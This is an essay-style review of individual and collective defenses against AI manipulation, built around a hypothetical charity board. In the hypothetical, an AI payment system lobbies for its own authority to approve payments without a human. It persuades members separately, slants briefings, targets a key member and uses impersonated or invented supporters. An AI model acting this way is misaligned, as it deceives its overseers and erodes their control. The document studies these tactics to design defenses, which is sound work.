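# Individual and Collective Defenses Against AI Manipulation

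## Which decisions one persuaded person can settle

Defenses against AI manipulation are the habits, rules and procedures that people use to keep an AI system from unfairly steering their decisions. The subject draws on psychology, philosophy and computer security. Courts and banks have always had to deal with liars, but the problem has become more pressing now that AI systems out-argue expert human persuaders in text conversation. Such a system can talk to every member of a committee at once, for as long as each is willing to listen. Much of the disagreement in the field is about whether to first protect each person's judgment or the arrangements under which people decide together.

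Before taking sides in that disagreement, anyone designing or assessing a decision process should list the decisions that matter and mark each one that a single persuaded person could settle.

### Persuasion, manipulation and defense

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. For example, a neighbor might persuade a driver to take the train by showing him that it is cheaper. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment rather than by giving them good reasons. For instance, a caller might falsely claim to work for a bank's fraud team and tell a customer that her account will be empty in ten minutes unless she reads out a code. The deadline is there to stop her from thinking.

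An individual defense is anything meant to make one person harder to manipulate, such as training, a warning or a habit of checking. The customer uses one if she hangs up and calls the number on her card. Another is lateral reading, the fact-checkers' practice of leaving an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) count it among the skills worth teaching.

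A collective defense is a rule, role or group procedure meant to keep a decision sound even if someone has manipulated some of the participants. For example, a joint account may need both holders' signatures. Some collective defenses are so old that people rarely think of them as defenses. In court each side attacks the other's case, and scientists compete to find errors in one another's work. Chater and Loewenstein note in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that this competition partly offsets the common habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Training a whole staff is still an individual defense, because it works only by changing each person who attends.

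Basol's *Designing AI for humans* finds no cohesive framework for defining or regulating AI manipulation. It separates three levels: design choices such as ranking algorithms, outsiders who use AI to deceive, and influence that emerges from an AI system without any human intending it. A definition based on how the influence works, rather than on intentions, covers all three. But it is hard to apply in practice, because the person being influenced often cannot tell an honest argument from a slanted one until somebody checks the facts. A collective defense therefore should not depend on anyone spotting the manipulation as it happens.

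### A board and its list

Suppose a charity has a board of five, and an AI system prepares its payments for a human to approve. The board must decide whether the system may approve payments without a human. A motion needs three votes to pass. The system also drafts briefing papers and answers members' questions, and it argues for the change, either directly or through agents (other AI programs that act for it). There may well be good reasons to say yes, but the board will hear most of them from the system that would gain the power.

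On paper, no single member can settle the matter, because the charity's approval rule (the number or combination of people who must agree before anyone acts) requires three people. But one member may be able to settle some related decisions alone.

| Decision | Who can settle it | One person alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the new payment policy | Three of five board members | No |
| Set the agenda and word the motion | The chair | Yes |
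| Choose who or what drafts the briefing papers | The secretary | Yes |
| Start a "trial" of automatic approval for small sums | The finance manager | Yes |
| Raise the ceiling on those sums in the software | Any of twelve staff with administrator rights | Yes, any one of them |
| Release a large payment today | The treasurer and one other signatory | No, if the other signatory really looks |
| Suspend automatic approval | Any board member | Yes, by design |

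The policy vote is one of the safer decisions on the list, though it will get nearly all the attention. The system could obtain most of what it asks for without a vote by persuading the finance manager to open a trial and one administrator to lift the limit. The list therefore has to cover what people can do in practice, including acts that nobody in the building would call decisions, such as changing settings, granting exceptions, approving renewals and starting pilots.

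How dangerous a decision marked in the last column is depends on how much harm the act could do and whether others could undo it in time. Members can object to a badly worded motion at the meeting, but a software change takes effect at once, and money that leaves overnight may not come back. Suspending the system is less dangerous for the charity. If a liar talks someone into it, the result is late invoices and some irritation, which the charity can tolerate. A hospital whose suppliers need paying by noon might not be able to. The usual remedy for the dangerous rows is a two-person rule, which requires approval from a second person so that no one can carry out a given action alone.

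The number of people who hold each power also matters. Suppose each of the twelve administrators has a 95 percent chance of resisting a given campaign of persuasion, a figure chosen only for illustration. If their chances are independent, all twelve resist with a probability of 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. The campaign therefore has about a 46 percent chance of success, even though each administrator is hard to persuade. In general, if each of *n* people gives way with probability *p* and any one of them is enough, the campaign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Taking administrator rights away from ten of the twelve would reduce that probability to just under 10 percent, even if the remaining two were no harder to persuade.

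In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security technologist Schneier treats systems of government as protocols for making group decisions, which people can hack by exploiting gaps in the rules. He argues that these systems mostly react after the event because one person could traditionally do only so much damage. The same was roughly true of payments offices, where a clerk with a checkbook could do limited harm before somebody read the bank statement. Now a clerk who changes one setting may authorize thousands of payments by morning.

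### Stronger minds or better rules

The charity's finance manager can start the trial alone, so one option is to make her harder to fool. This option rests on the view that sound decisions depend on people who can judge reasons, whatever rules surround them. The psychologists Herzog and Hertwig defend a version of this view under the name of boosting, which means teaching people skills of judgment that they can use for their own ends or decline to use. *Nudging and Boosting*, an earlier paper by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, distinguishes boosts from nudges, which change how options appear (a default setting, fruit at eye level) to steer people without forbidding anything. Behavior tends to revert when a nudge is removed, whereas a lasting boost should leave people with a skill.

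The case for boosting starts with a dispute over the evidence that people reason badly. Herzog and Hertwig point out that many of the famous demonstrations of human error gave people a written puzzle with little chance to practice and rarely any feedback. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s more often let people repeat a task and see the results, and psychologists of that time concluded that people were decent intuitive statisticians. The way a problem is presented also affects how well people solve it. Suppose that 10 percent of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis, that 80 percent of patients with sepsis show certain symptoms, and that 10 percent of patients without it show them too. How likely is it that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis? The problem is hard to solve in percentages but nearly trivial when restated as numbers of patients: of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis and 8 of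 them show the symptoms, while 9 of the other 90 also do, so the answer is 8 out of 17, or 47 percent. People can learn to make this conversion themselves, and those who have learned it don't need a well-meaning official to do it for them.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are fairly good at working out whom to trust, and that mass persuasion by preachers, politicians or advertisers almost never changes public opinion much. He thinks people are, if anything, too hard to influence. A reviewer of his book *Not Born Yesterday* for Traditions of Conflict agrees that the average person's gullibility has been greatly exaggerated, but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful.

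That doubt matters more in the charity's office than it would in an election, because a message that persuades only one person in a hundred fails as mass persuasion but succeeds if that person has administrator rights. It is also unclear whether people's ordinary defenses engage at all when the speaker is a machine. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the optimization that makes conversational AI useful may also give it traits that bypass the checks people evolved for judging what others tell them. Mercier's general case can hold even if this hypothesis is right, but the hypothesis is a reason to test his conclusions about advertising before applying them to AI.

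The rival answer is that individual minds have limits that no course will remove, so defense has to come from people's surroundings and the rules. The philosopher Levy (2022) argues for this view in *Bad Beliefs*, on the grounds that people are rational animals but "never sufficiently rational on our own." Most of what anyone knows about vaccines or the climate comes from deferring to others, and deferring well means reading cues such as credentials, how many sources agree, and whether the speaker seems to share one's values. These cues are evidence, but they can be forged. Opponents of climate science, for example, set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change," whose reports copied the format of the official panel's. A reader misled by those reports may have reasoned no worse than a tourist who gets lost because pranksters tampered with the tourist office's map.

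Expertise only partly protects people from being misled. Levy's best example is Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of industry campaigns against inconvenient science. She admits in the book that in the early 1990s she taught her earth science class "both sides" of a supposed debate on acid rain, using arguments that other scientists had refuted years before. Levy therefore expects little from teaching critical thinking, whose benefits he describes as small and short-lived. He has more hope for what he calls epistemic engineering, which means managing the surroundings people take their cues from, for instance by making it hard for non-experts to pass as experts. In reply to critics, he maintained that good thinking is distributed across many people, but acknowledged gaps and unanswered questions.

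Chater and Loewenstein, a behavioral scientist and an economist, reach a similar conclusion from the study of public policy. What they call an i-frame remedy helps individuals do better within the existing rules, while an s-frame remedy changes the system of rules, norms and institutions. They observe that human bodies have hardly changed over recorded history, and that people withstand cold and hunger better than their ancestors did because of technology, markets and law. They suspect that the same is true of weaknesses of thought. Both had spent years on i-frame remedies before they decided that the emphasis was a mistake, partly because the results were so modest. Across 126 trials by two large US nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 percentage points for the nudges in academic journals.

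They also worry that small remedies displace large ones. In experiments they cite, telling people about a nudge toward green energy lowered support for a carbon tax, and support rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. If this effect extends beyond energy policy, a board that has just paid for a course on spotting manipulation might feel that it has dealt with the problem of the finance manager.

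All this is weaker evidence against boosting than it may seem. The 126 trials tested nudges, which Herzog and Hertwig also criticize. Levy defends nudges as a way of giving people evidence, so those who favor changing people's surroundings disagree about the method. Neither camp wants only one kind of remedy. Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two kinds can work together, and that many s-frame policies disappoint or backfire. Herzog and Hertwig describe boosts as a first response while slower systemic measures catch up. They grant that skills alone are not enough, but they would call it negligent to leave people without them.

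Where to put the first effort is still disputed, but for a decision that one person can settle, it seems fairly clear that adding a second approver should come first. Training the finance manager lowers the chance that she gives way, but a second approver can still block the decision if she does. Levy gives a small example. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian, maintained an influential list of journals that print poor research for a fee. He closed it after some eight years, and there is evidence that pressure from the publishers played a part. Levy thinks a group would have been better able to resist, since its members can share the pressure and support one another.

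Rules still need capable people. Levy concedes that frauds can imitate institutions as well as credentials, and a board can repeal its own two-person rule if the AI system persuades three members that it is outdated. The second approver must also be able to judge what he is approving. If he signs whatever the finance manager has signed, the charity in effect has only one approver.

### Four ways the board can fail

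When no one person can settle a decision, an AI system seeking a particular outcome has to persuade several people, or appear to have persuaded them. The board's vote on automatic payments can go wrong in four ways, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

The simplest way for the system to win the vote is to persuade enough members separately. It talks to each member in private, finds the argument that suits them (cost for the treasurer, staff workload for someone else), and stops when it has three votes. No member needs to influence another. Requiring four votes would make this harder.

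Extra votes help much less if all the members rely on a common source, such as an adviser, model or document, that can mislead several of them at once. Suppose all five read a briefing that the system drafted, and it leaves out a similar scheme that went badly elsewhere. Five honest and careful readers may then reach the same wrong conclusion. They could even debate it at length and only confirm to one another what they had all read.

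Persuading one member is sometimes enough to control a group's decision. A key member is a person whose vote, rank or reputation moves other members or settles the outcome. If two members of a five-member board always follow the treasurer on financial decisions, whoever persuades the treasurer has three votes, a majority. This is a persuasion cascade, in which members already won over cause others to follow. Capture means gaining control of a group's decision by winning over enough members or the right ones, and on this board it may take a single conversation. The two followers need not have talked to the AI system at all, and any training they had in resisting one would not come to mind while they listened to a colleague they trust.

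An AI system can also use false peers, which are artificial or impersonated participants who appear to be independent colleagues or supporters. For example, it might send an email in a fellow member's name saying that she now supports the proposal, or messages from a dozen invented finance officers at other charities saying how well automatic approval has worked for them. The system has not yet persuaded any real person, but a hesitant member will count the apparent agreement in the proposal's favor. On Levy's account, this would be reasonable, because agreement among many sources is normally evidence.

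One of these failures can also lead to another. The invented finance officers might convince the treasurer, and the two members who follow him might then vote as he does. The minutes would show an ordinary vote of three to two.

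## How much to expect of individual resistance and training

Until the charity appoints a second approver, its finance manager must weigh the AI system's case for automatic payments by herself. Experiments give a rough idea of how hard that is and which kinds of help work.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

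AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Background | Their effect on listeners (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
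| 87 tournament winners | Best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. No individual layperson or debater had a larger estimated effect than the AI average.

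In the fourth experiment, participants talked to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift about 7 pence above the control group's, and AI raised it about 21 pence above.

AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, so knowledge did not cancel AI's advantage. Because these figures compare AI with humans, they do not show how far the better-informed participants moved overall. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

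By August 2025, newer AI models had outperformed human persuaders in at least one direct test. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every AI model moved opinions on immigration more than the human comparison condition did, with an average effect about 50% larger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had pooled seven older studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, well within chance). But its search ended in May 2025, the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7, and seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Results also varied widely between studies.

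### A limit on speed and length

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their messages grew longer and contained more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

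In the same experiment, the AI at full speed answered in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The likely explanation is the number of claims. Full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. A correlation across so few groups cannot prove that the claims caused the effect. The limit changed both speed and length, so it is unclear which mattered more.

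None of the listeners had been trained, and they were assigned to the slowed AI at random, so those who got it were no better informed or more wary than the rest. Yet the AI moved them 4.2 points less. That points to limiting how AI reaches people, for example with a rule on how fast and at what length it may write. Such a limit would not make the system harmless, because the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached elite debater and, unlike a debater, could hold the same conversation with all five board members at once.

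### From survey participants to a treasurer

The charity's treasurer might object that this evidence doesn't apply to him. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for 15 minutes and lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas he answers to auditors, knows the accounts and can ask for more time.

He has a point. The figures are average shifts on a rating scale, and someone who moves from 30 to 43 is still opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ when the stakes are higher. They also found that five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

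However, the fading of a persuasive effect helps only if the decision can wait. A board that votes in the same week acts on the fresh opinion, and the payments continue after its members have lost enthusiasm. An AI system that works in the charity's office can also raise the matter every day, and it is not known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Accountability may well make the treasurer more careful, but it does not give him more time, and a busy professional may check less than a volunteer with nothing else to do.

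The comparisons are therefore more useful than the 48 percent figure itself: AI versus skilled humans, fast AI versus slow AI, and people with some form of protection versus people without it. The 48 percent is not the chance that a skeptical treasurer gives in, which nobody has measured.

### Labels and warnings

The easiest protection to provide is telling people that they are talking to an AI. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no AI label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. People seem to have learned nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99 percent of every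 group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

Labels on written text have done no better at reducing persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy. They told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, lists experiments in which people judged a text less persuasive once they knew that AI had written it. These findings may be compatible, because a reader can rate a text as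 less persuasive because of its author and still end up agreeing with it. In another experiment in the survey, people were more willing to act on an AI's advice than a lawyer's, but that preference disappeared once they learned which was which. A label may therefore matter more to someone choosing between advisers.

Telling people what the system is for works much better. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label and the bot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, obtained a similar reduction with a few sentences of general warning. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they told some participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or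 manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48 percent. It did not significantly lower trust in AI in general, and also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference.

This is the best result in favor of individual defense, and a board could apply it by adding a paragraph to the top of each briefing paper. A general warning suits the charity better than a disclosure of the AI's instructions, because an operator can misreport those instructions, and a system that argues for its own promotion without instructions has none to disclose. Either kind of notice may lose its effect as people get used to it. It is also unclear whether warned people become better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just become harder to persuade, which would be a loss when the AI is right.

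A warning also leaves half the effect in place. If it halved each of the twelve administrators' risk of giving way (a generous assumption, since the experiments measured attitudes rather than actions), the chance that at least one gives way would fall from 46 percent to about 26 percent. Cutting the number of administrators to two would reduce that chance more than the warning would.

Warnings may help even less when people are choosing something and have no opinion to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a random fifth of a book catalog as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent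 did, and fewer than one in four of them noticed any steering. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labeled each sponsored title, 55.5 percent still chose one, and the drop from 61.2 percent could be due to chance. Readers with no strong preference may have seen little reason to resist. A finance manager choosing among unfamiliar payment products could be in much the same position, with more money at stake.

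### Training against phishing

Employers have spent years trying to help their staff resist deception, mostly phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. A phishing email is cruder than a conversation with an AI, and clicking a link takes less thought than deciding how to vote. But the phishing field studies involve real employees at work, unlike the opinion experiments.

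*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. Those who clicked saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. Across the ten emails used, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. How recently employees had taken the annual security course made no significant difference. The subject of the email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, and 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

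Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. An attacker who can keep trying can succeed without gullible targets. Someone with a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of eight independent attempts has a 57 percent chance of clicking at least once (1 − 0.9⁸).

Part of the problem is that employees received little of the training. Only people who clicked saw the page, more than half of visits lasted under ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of visitors finished the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email. But they may have been more careful to begin with, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether the others would benefit as much if they finished.

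Making the training compulsory does not appear to solve this. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, most of whom completed either a lecture with a quiz or the lecture plus exercises before receiving a test email. Neither course significantly changed how many people clicked or how many reported the message, though the untrained comparison group had only 462 people. In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that showing people a training page after they clicked could make them more likely to fall for later attacks. They also found that warnings on suspicious emails worked well, as did pooling employees' reports.

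*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between people. But a click followed by a training page also raised the chance of clicking next time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, and that urged people to report suspicious messages, could largely remove this effect. The effect was larger among employees who engaged with the page than among those who closed it, which fits the idea that people become bolder when a mistake has no consequences and is followed by a lesson.

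Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of invulnerability, the belief that deceptive persuasion works mainly on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught participants to recognize advertisements that relied on bogus authority. The lesson worked best after a procedure that showed participants they were vulnerable themselves. The e-book readers who felt no steering would have had little reason to defend themselves, whatever skills they had.

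The hospital's results suggest that catching people with a simulated phishing email isn't enough to cure this illusion if the lesson lasts only ten seconds. A board that wants to try the idea could have its members argue with the payment system about a practice motion and then go through the transcript together, looking for what the system left out. That suggestion is a guess based on the research on advertising, and it doesn't justify relaxing an approval rule.

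### Inoculation and general suspicion

Another approach, inoculation, teaches people manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weak dose of misinformation so that they will recognize the real thing later. In the best-known example, a browser game called Bad News, players learn six common techniques by spreading false stories to build a following.

The dispute over whether training works is about what counts as success. Suppose a board member reads five true claims and five false ones, and accepts four of the true and three of the false. After a course, she accepts three of the true and two of the false. She now believes fewer false claims, but only because she believes less of everything. If an evaluation measured only her response to the false claims, the course would appear successful, although her ability to tell true claims from false ones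 has hardly changed.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that the game mostly makes players more suspicious of all news without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. An earlier re-analysis by two of them measured these effects separately and found this pattern in all but two cases. In one of the exceptions, about 1,000 people in India improved markedly, but they had all rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterward, and the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first, the game neither improved discernment nor raised suspicion.

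Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of analysis in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They re-examined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general. Each side has some stake in the answer, since a co-author of the favorable analysis co-led the first evaluation of Bad News, and two of the critics wrote the unfavorable re-analysis. The larger pool of data makes some benefit seem likely, but most of the significant improvements that Seabrooke and colleagues list are small.

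A more serious limitation for the board is that these tests ask people to tell true headlines from false ones, because a payment system could make its case using only true statements. Training aimed at AI itself may transfer better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model gave in to AI persuasion less often across three scenarios combined, though there were probably too few participants to establish the effect in any one scenario.

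### A perfectly rational user

Suppose training worked perfectly and turned the finance manager into an ideal reasoner. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a person talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user has just said. The chatbot in their model has no position of its own to argue for and only flatters the user.

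The user starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice one the more strongly she believes it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and otherwise points away from it, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one reports whatever best supports the view she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

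If a user takes the chatbot to be impartial, each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5) toward one answer or the other. Twelve more reports for one answer than for the other make her over 99 percent sure, since 1.5¹² is about 130. If she voices an early lean toward the wrong answer, the chatbot gives her reports that support it, and she becomes more likely to voice it again. When the chatbot flattered in every reply, half of the simulated users became at least 99 percent confident of something false within 100 rounds.

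Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not end it. A piece of evidence drawn at random supports the false view 40 percent of the time. When the user voices that view, a chatbot that can choose between two pieces will find support for it unless both point toward the truth, so it can confirm her view with a true statement 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent, of the time.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might flatter her, and she tried to work out from its replies how often it did. This helped a great deal, but chatbots that flattered in 10 to 50 percent of their replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Occasional flattery mixed with honest answers is harder to detect than constant flattery. A chatbot that selected true facts did more damage to this warned user than one that made facts up, probably because selection is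 harder to detect.

A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, who may be more stubborn than the ideal reasoner or may stop using the chatbot. But it weakens the hope that reasoning well enough would keep a person safe. A treasurer who half suspects that manual checks are a waste of time, and who keeps asking the system about them, could become sure of it without making a logical error. The user in the model gets all her facts from the chatbot, so she can't recover what it left out by thinking harder about what it told her, and would need to hear from someone with other sources.

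## Asking colleagues: whether groups judge better than their members

A treasurer who suspects that manual payment checks are a waste of time could ask a colleague instead of going back to the AI system. The colleague may know something he doesn't, for example that a nearby charity lost money under a similar scheme. She may also spot a mistake in his figures that he has repeatedly missed. And he has to defend his view to someone who doesn't already share it, which helps because people often only discover they can't explain something when they try.

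Voting can make a group more accurate than its members, because a majority can override one person's mistake, but members learn nothing from a vote alone. Whether a board should spend an evening discussing a question therefore depends on what discussion would add to a vote.

### What talking adds to counting votes

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University published an experiment in which students judged whether social media posts about health, civics and science were true. Forty groups of three discussed each post and had to agree on an answer, while 124 students worked alone. The groups caught 89.5 percent of the false posts and the individuals caught 82.1 percent. On true posts, the groups and individuals scored about the same (71.0 and 69.8 percent). The groups had therefore not caught more falsehoods simply by doubting everything, as critics say players of the Bad News game do.

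The researchers then drew random trios from the students who had worked alone and took each trio's majority vote. Without any discussion, these trios caught 90.1 percent of the false posts. For this task, three separate opinions worked as well as a discussion and were easier to collect. The trios did badly only when all three members had to be right, catching 57.1 percent, so a group that has to be unanimous seems to need discussion.

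Experiments on lie detection had different results. In 2015, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago had people judge, alone or in groups, whether speakers were lying. Groups did slightly better, but only when their members conferred before reaching a conclusion, according to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*. In one of the four experiments, groups were right 53.2 percent of the time and individuals 48.7 percent (Business Standard, 2015). However, *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, lists one study of pairs and one of groups of three to six in which groups detected deception no better than individuals did.

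These results may be compatible, because a majority vote helps only when people are right more often than not. Most of the Stanford students were, so a majority vote canceled out many of their errors. When people detect lies about as well as chance, voting doesn't help, and any improvement has to come from what they tell one another.

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students judge political and general-knowledge claims in groups of five that decided by majority. Some groups voted without communicating, and others could first chat by text for up to three minutes. The researchers sorted the claims by how often students had judged them correctly beforehand.

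| Claims | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, after chat | Group decisions correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On hard claims, where most people started out wrong, a majority vote without discussion did worse than a single voter, and discussion doubled the groups' success rate. On easy claims, discussion made the groups less accurate, even though individual votes became, if anything, slightly more accurate. This is probably because people who have just talked to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote no longer cancels them out.

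An AI system that has misled most of a board has in effect turned an easy question into a hard one. In a quick vote, the board would then adopt the error. Discussion offers a better chance of correcting it, but still a modest one. Groups that talked got fewer than half of the hard claims right, even though no outside persuader was trying to mislead them.

One member can sometimes change a mistaken majority's mind. Research summarized in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* suggests that this happens when the member can demonstrate the right answer in terms the others accept, and that the strength of the argument matters more than the speaker's confidence. The charity's secretary can demonstrate that the briefing paper omits a scheme that failed elsewhere by showing the board the other charity's report. But she has no such proof that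 the board will regret automatic payments in three years, and on a point like that, a fluent AI system may produce more arguments than she can.

### Knowledge that stays with one member

The secretary's report helps only if she mentions it, and group members often keep such information to themselves. They spend much of their time discussing what everybody already knows. Psychologists study this habit with a hidden profile task, in which each member holds part of the evidence and the group can find the best option only by pooling it.

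In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three, who had to choose among three candidates for a faculty post. The whole group knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately held two more. Each person's own information pointed to a different candidate. Groups working without help agreed on the best candidate only 32.6 percent of the time. On average, they mentioned 1.7 of the six private facts about that candidate.

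Other groups had an AI facilitator that did not know the right answer. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives when members seemed to agree too early. These groups chose correctly 56.5 percent of the time, whether the facilitator wrote to everyone or to each member privately.

An earlier and larger experiment, Alsobay's (2025) *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, was less encouraging. It had 1,475 people in 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got the groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator improved their final decisions. Sharing somewhat more may not be enough if the decisive fact stays hidden. The two experiments also used different tasks and AI models, so it is hard to say which result a real board should expect.

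The charity's payment system would be an awkward choice to facilitate a debate about its own powers, because it could choose whom to prompt and what to leave out of the summary. A person with a short list can do the useful part of the job by asking each member, before the debate, for one relevant fact that the others may not have.

### An alarm that one person can raise

A group can also protect itself without reaching a joint judgment. In the phishing trial by Lain and colleagues, in which the training page backfired, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails. A single report can protect thousands of employees if somebody acts on it, whereas a majority vote is right only when most voters are.

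The button worked well. About 10 percent of the reports on simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and at least one report would very likely arrive in the first five minutes. In the last five months of the study, reports of real phishing emails led to the discovery of 252 large campaigns, with 28,830 messages in total.

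Individual reporters did not have to be especially accurate. About 68 percent of reports were correct, and because software sorted them first, IT staff had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day. Employees showed no sign of tiring of the reporting button over 15 months, and those who were told their reports were correct went on to report more.

Having twelve administrators made the charity more vulnerable, but it also makes a report more likely, and a single report is enough. Employees who used computers for varied work were the most active reporters, reporting 22 percent of the simulated emails they received. At that rate, and if people act independently, at least one of twelve administrators would report a message about 95 percent of the time, and at least one of five board members about 71 percent of the time. Employees who used only specialized software reported 7.6 percent, which would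 lower the board's figure to about 33 percent. Lain and colleagues doubt whether their results extend to very small organizations.

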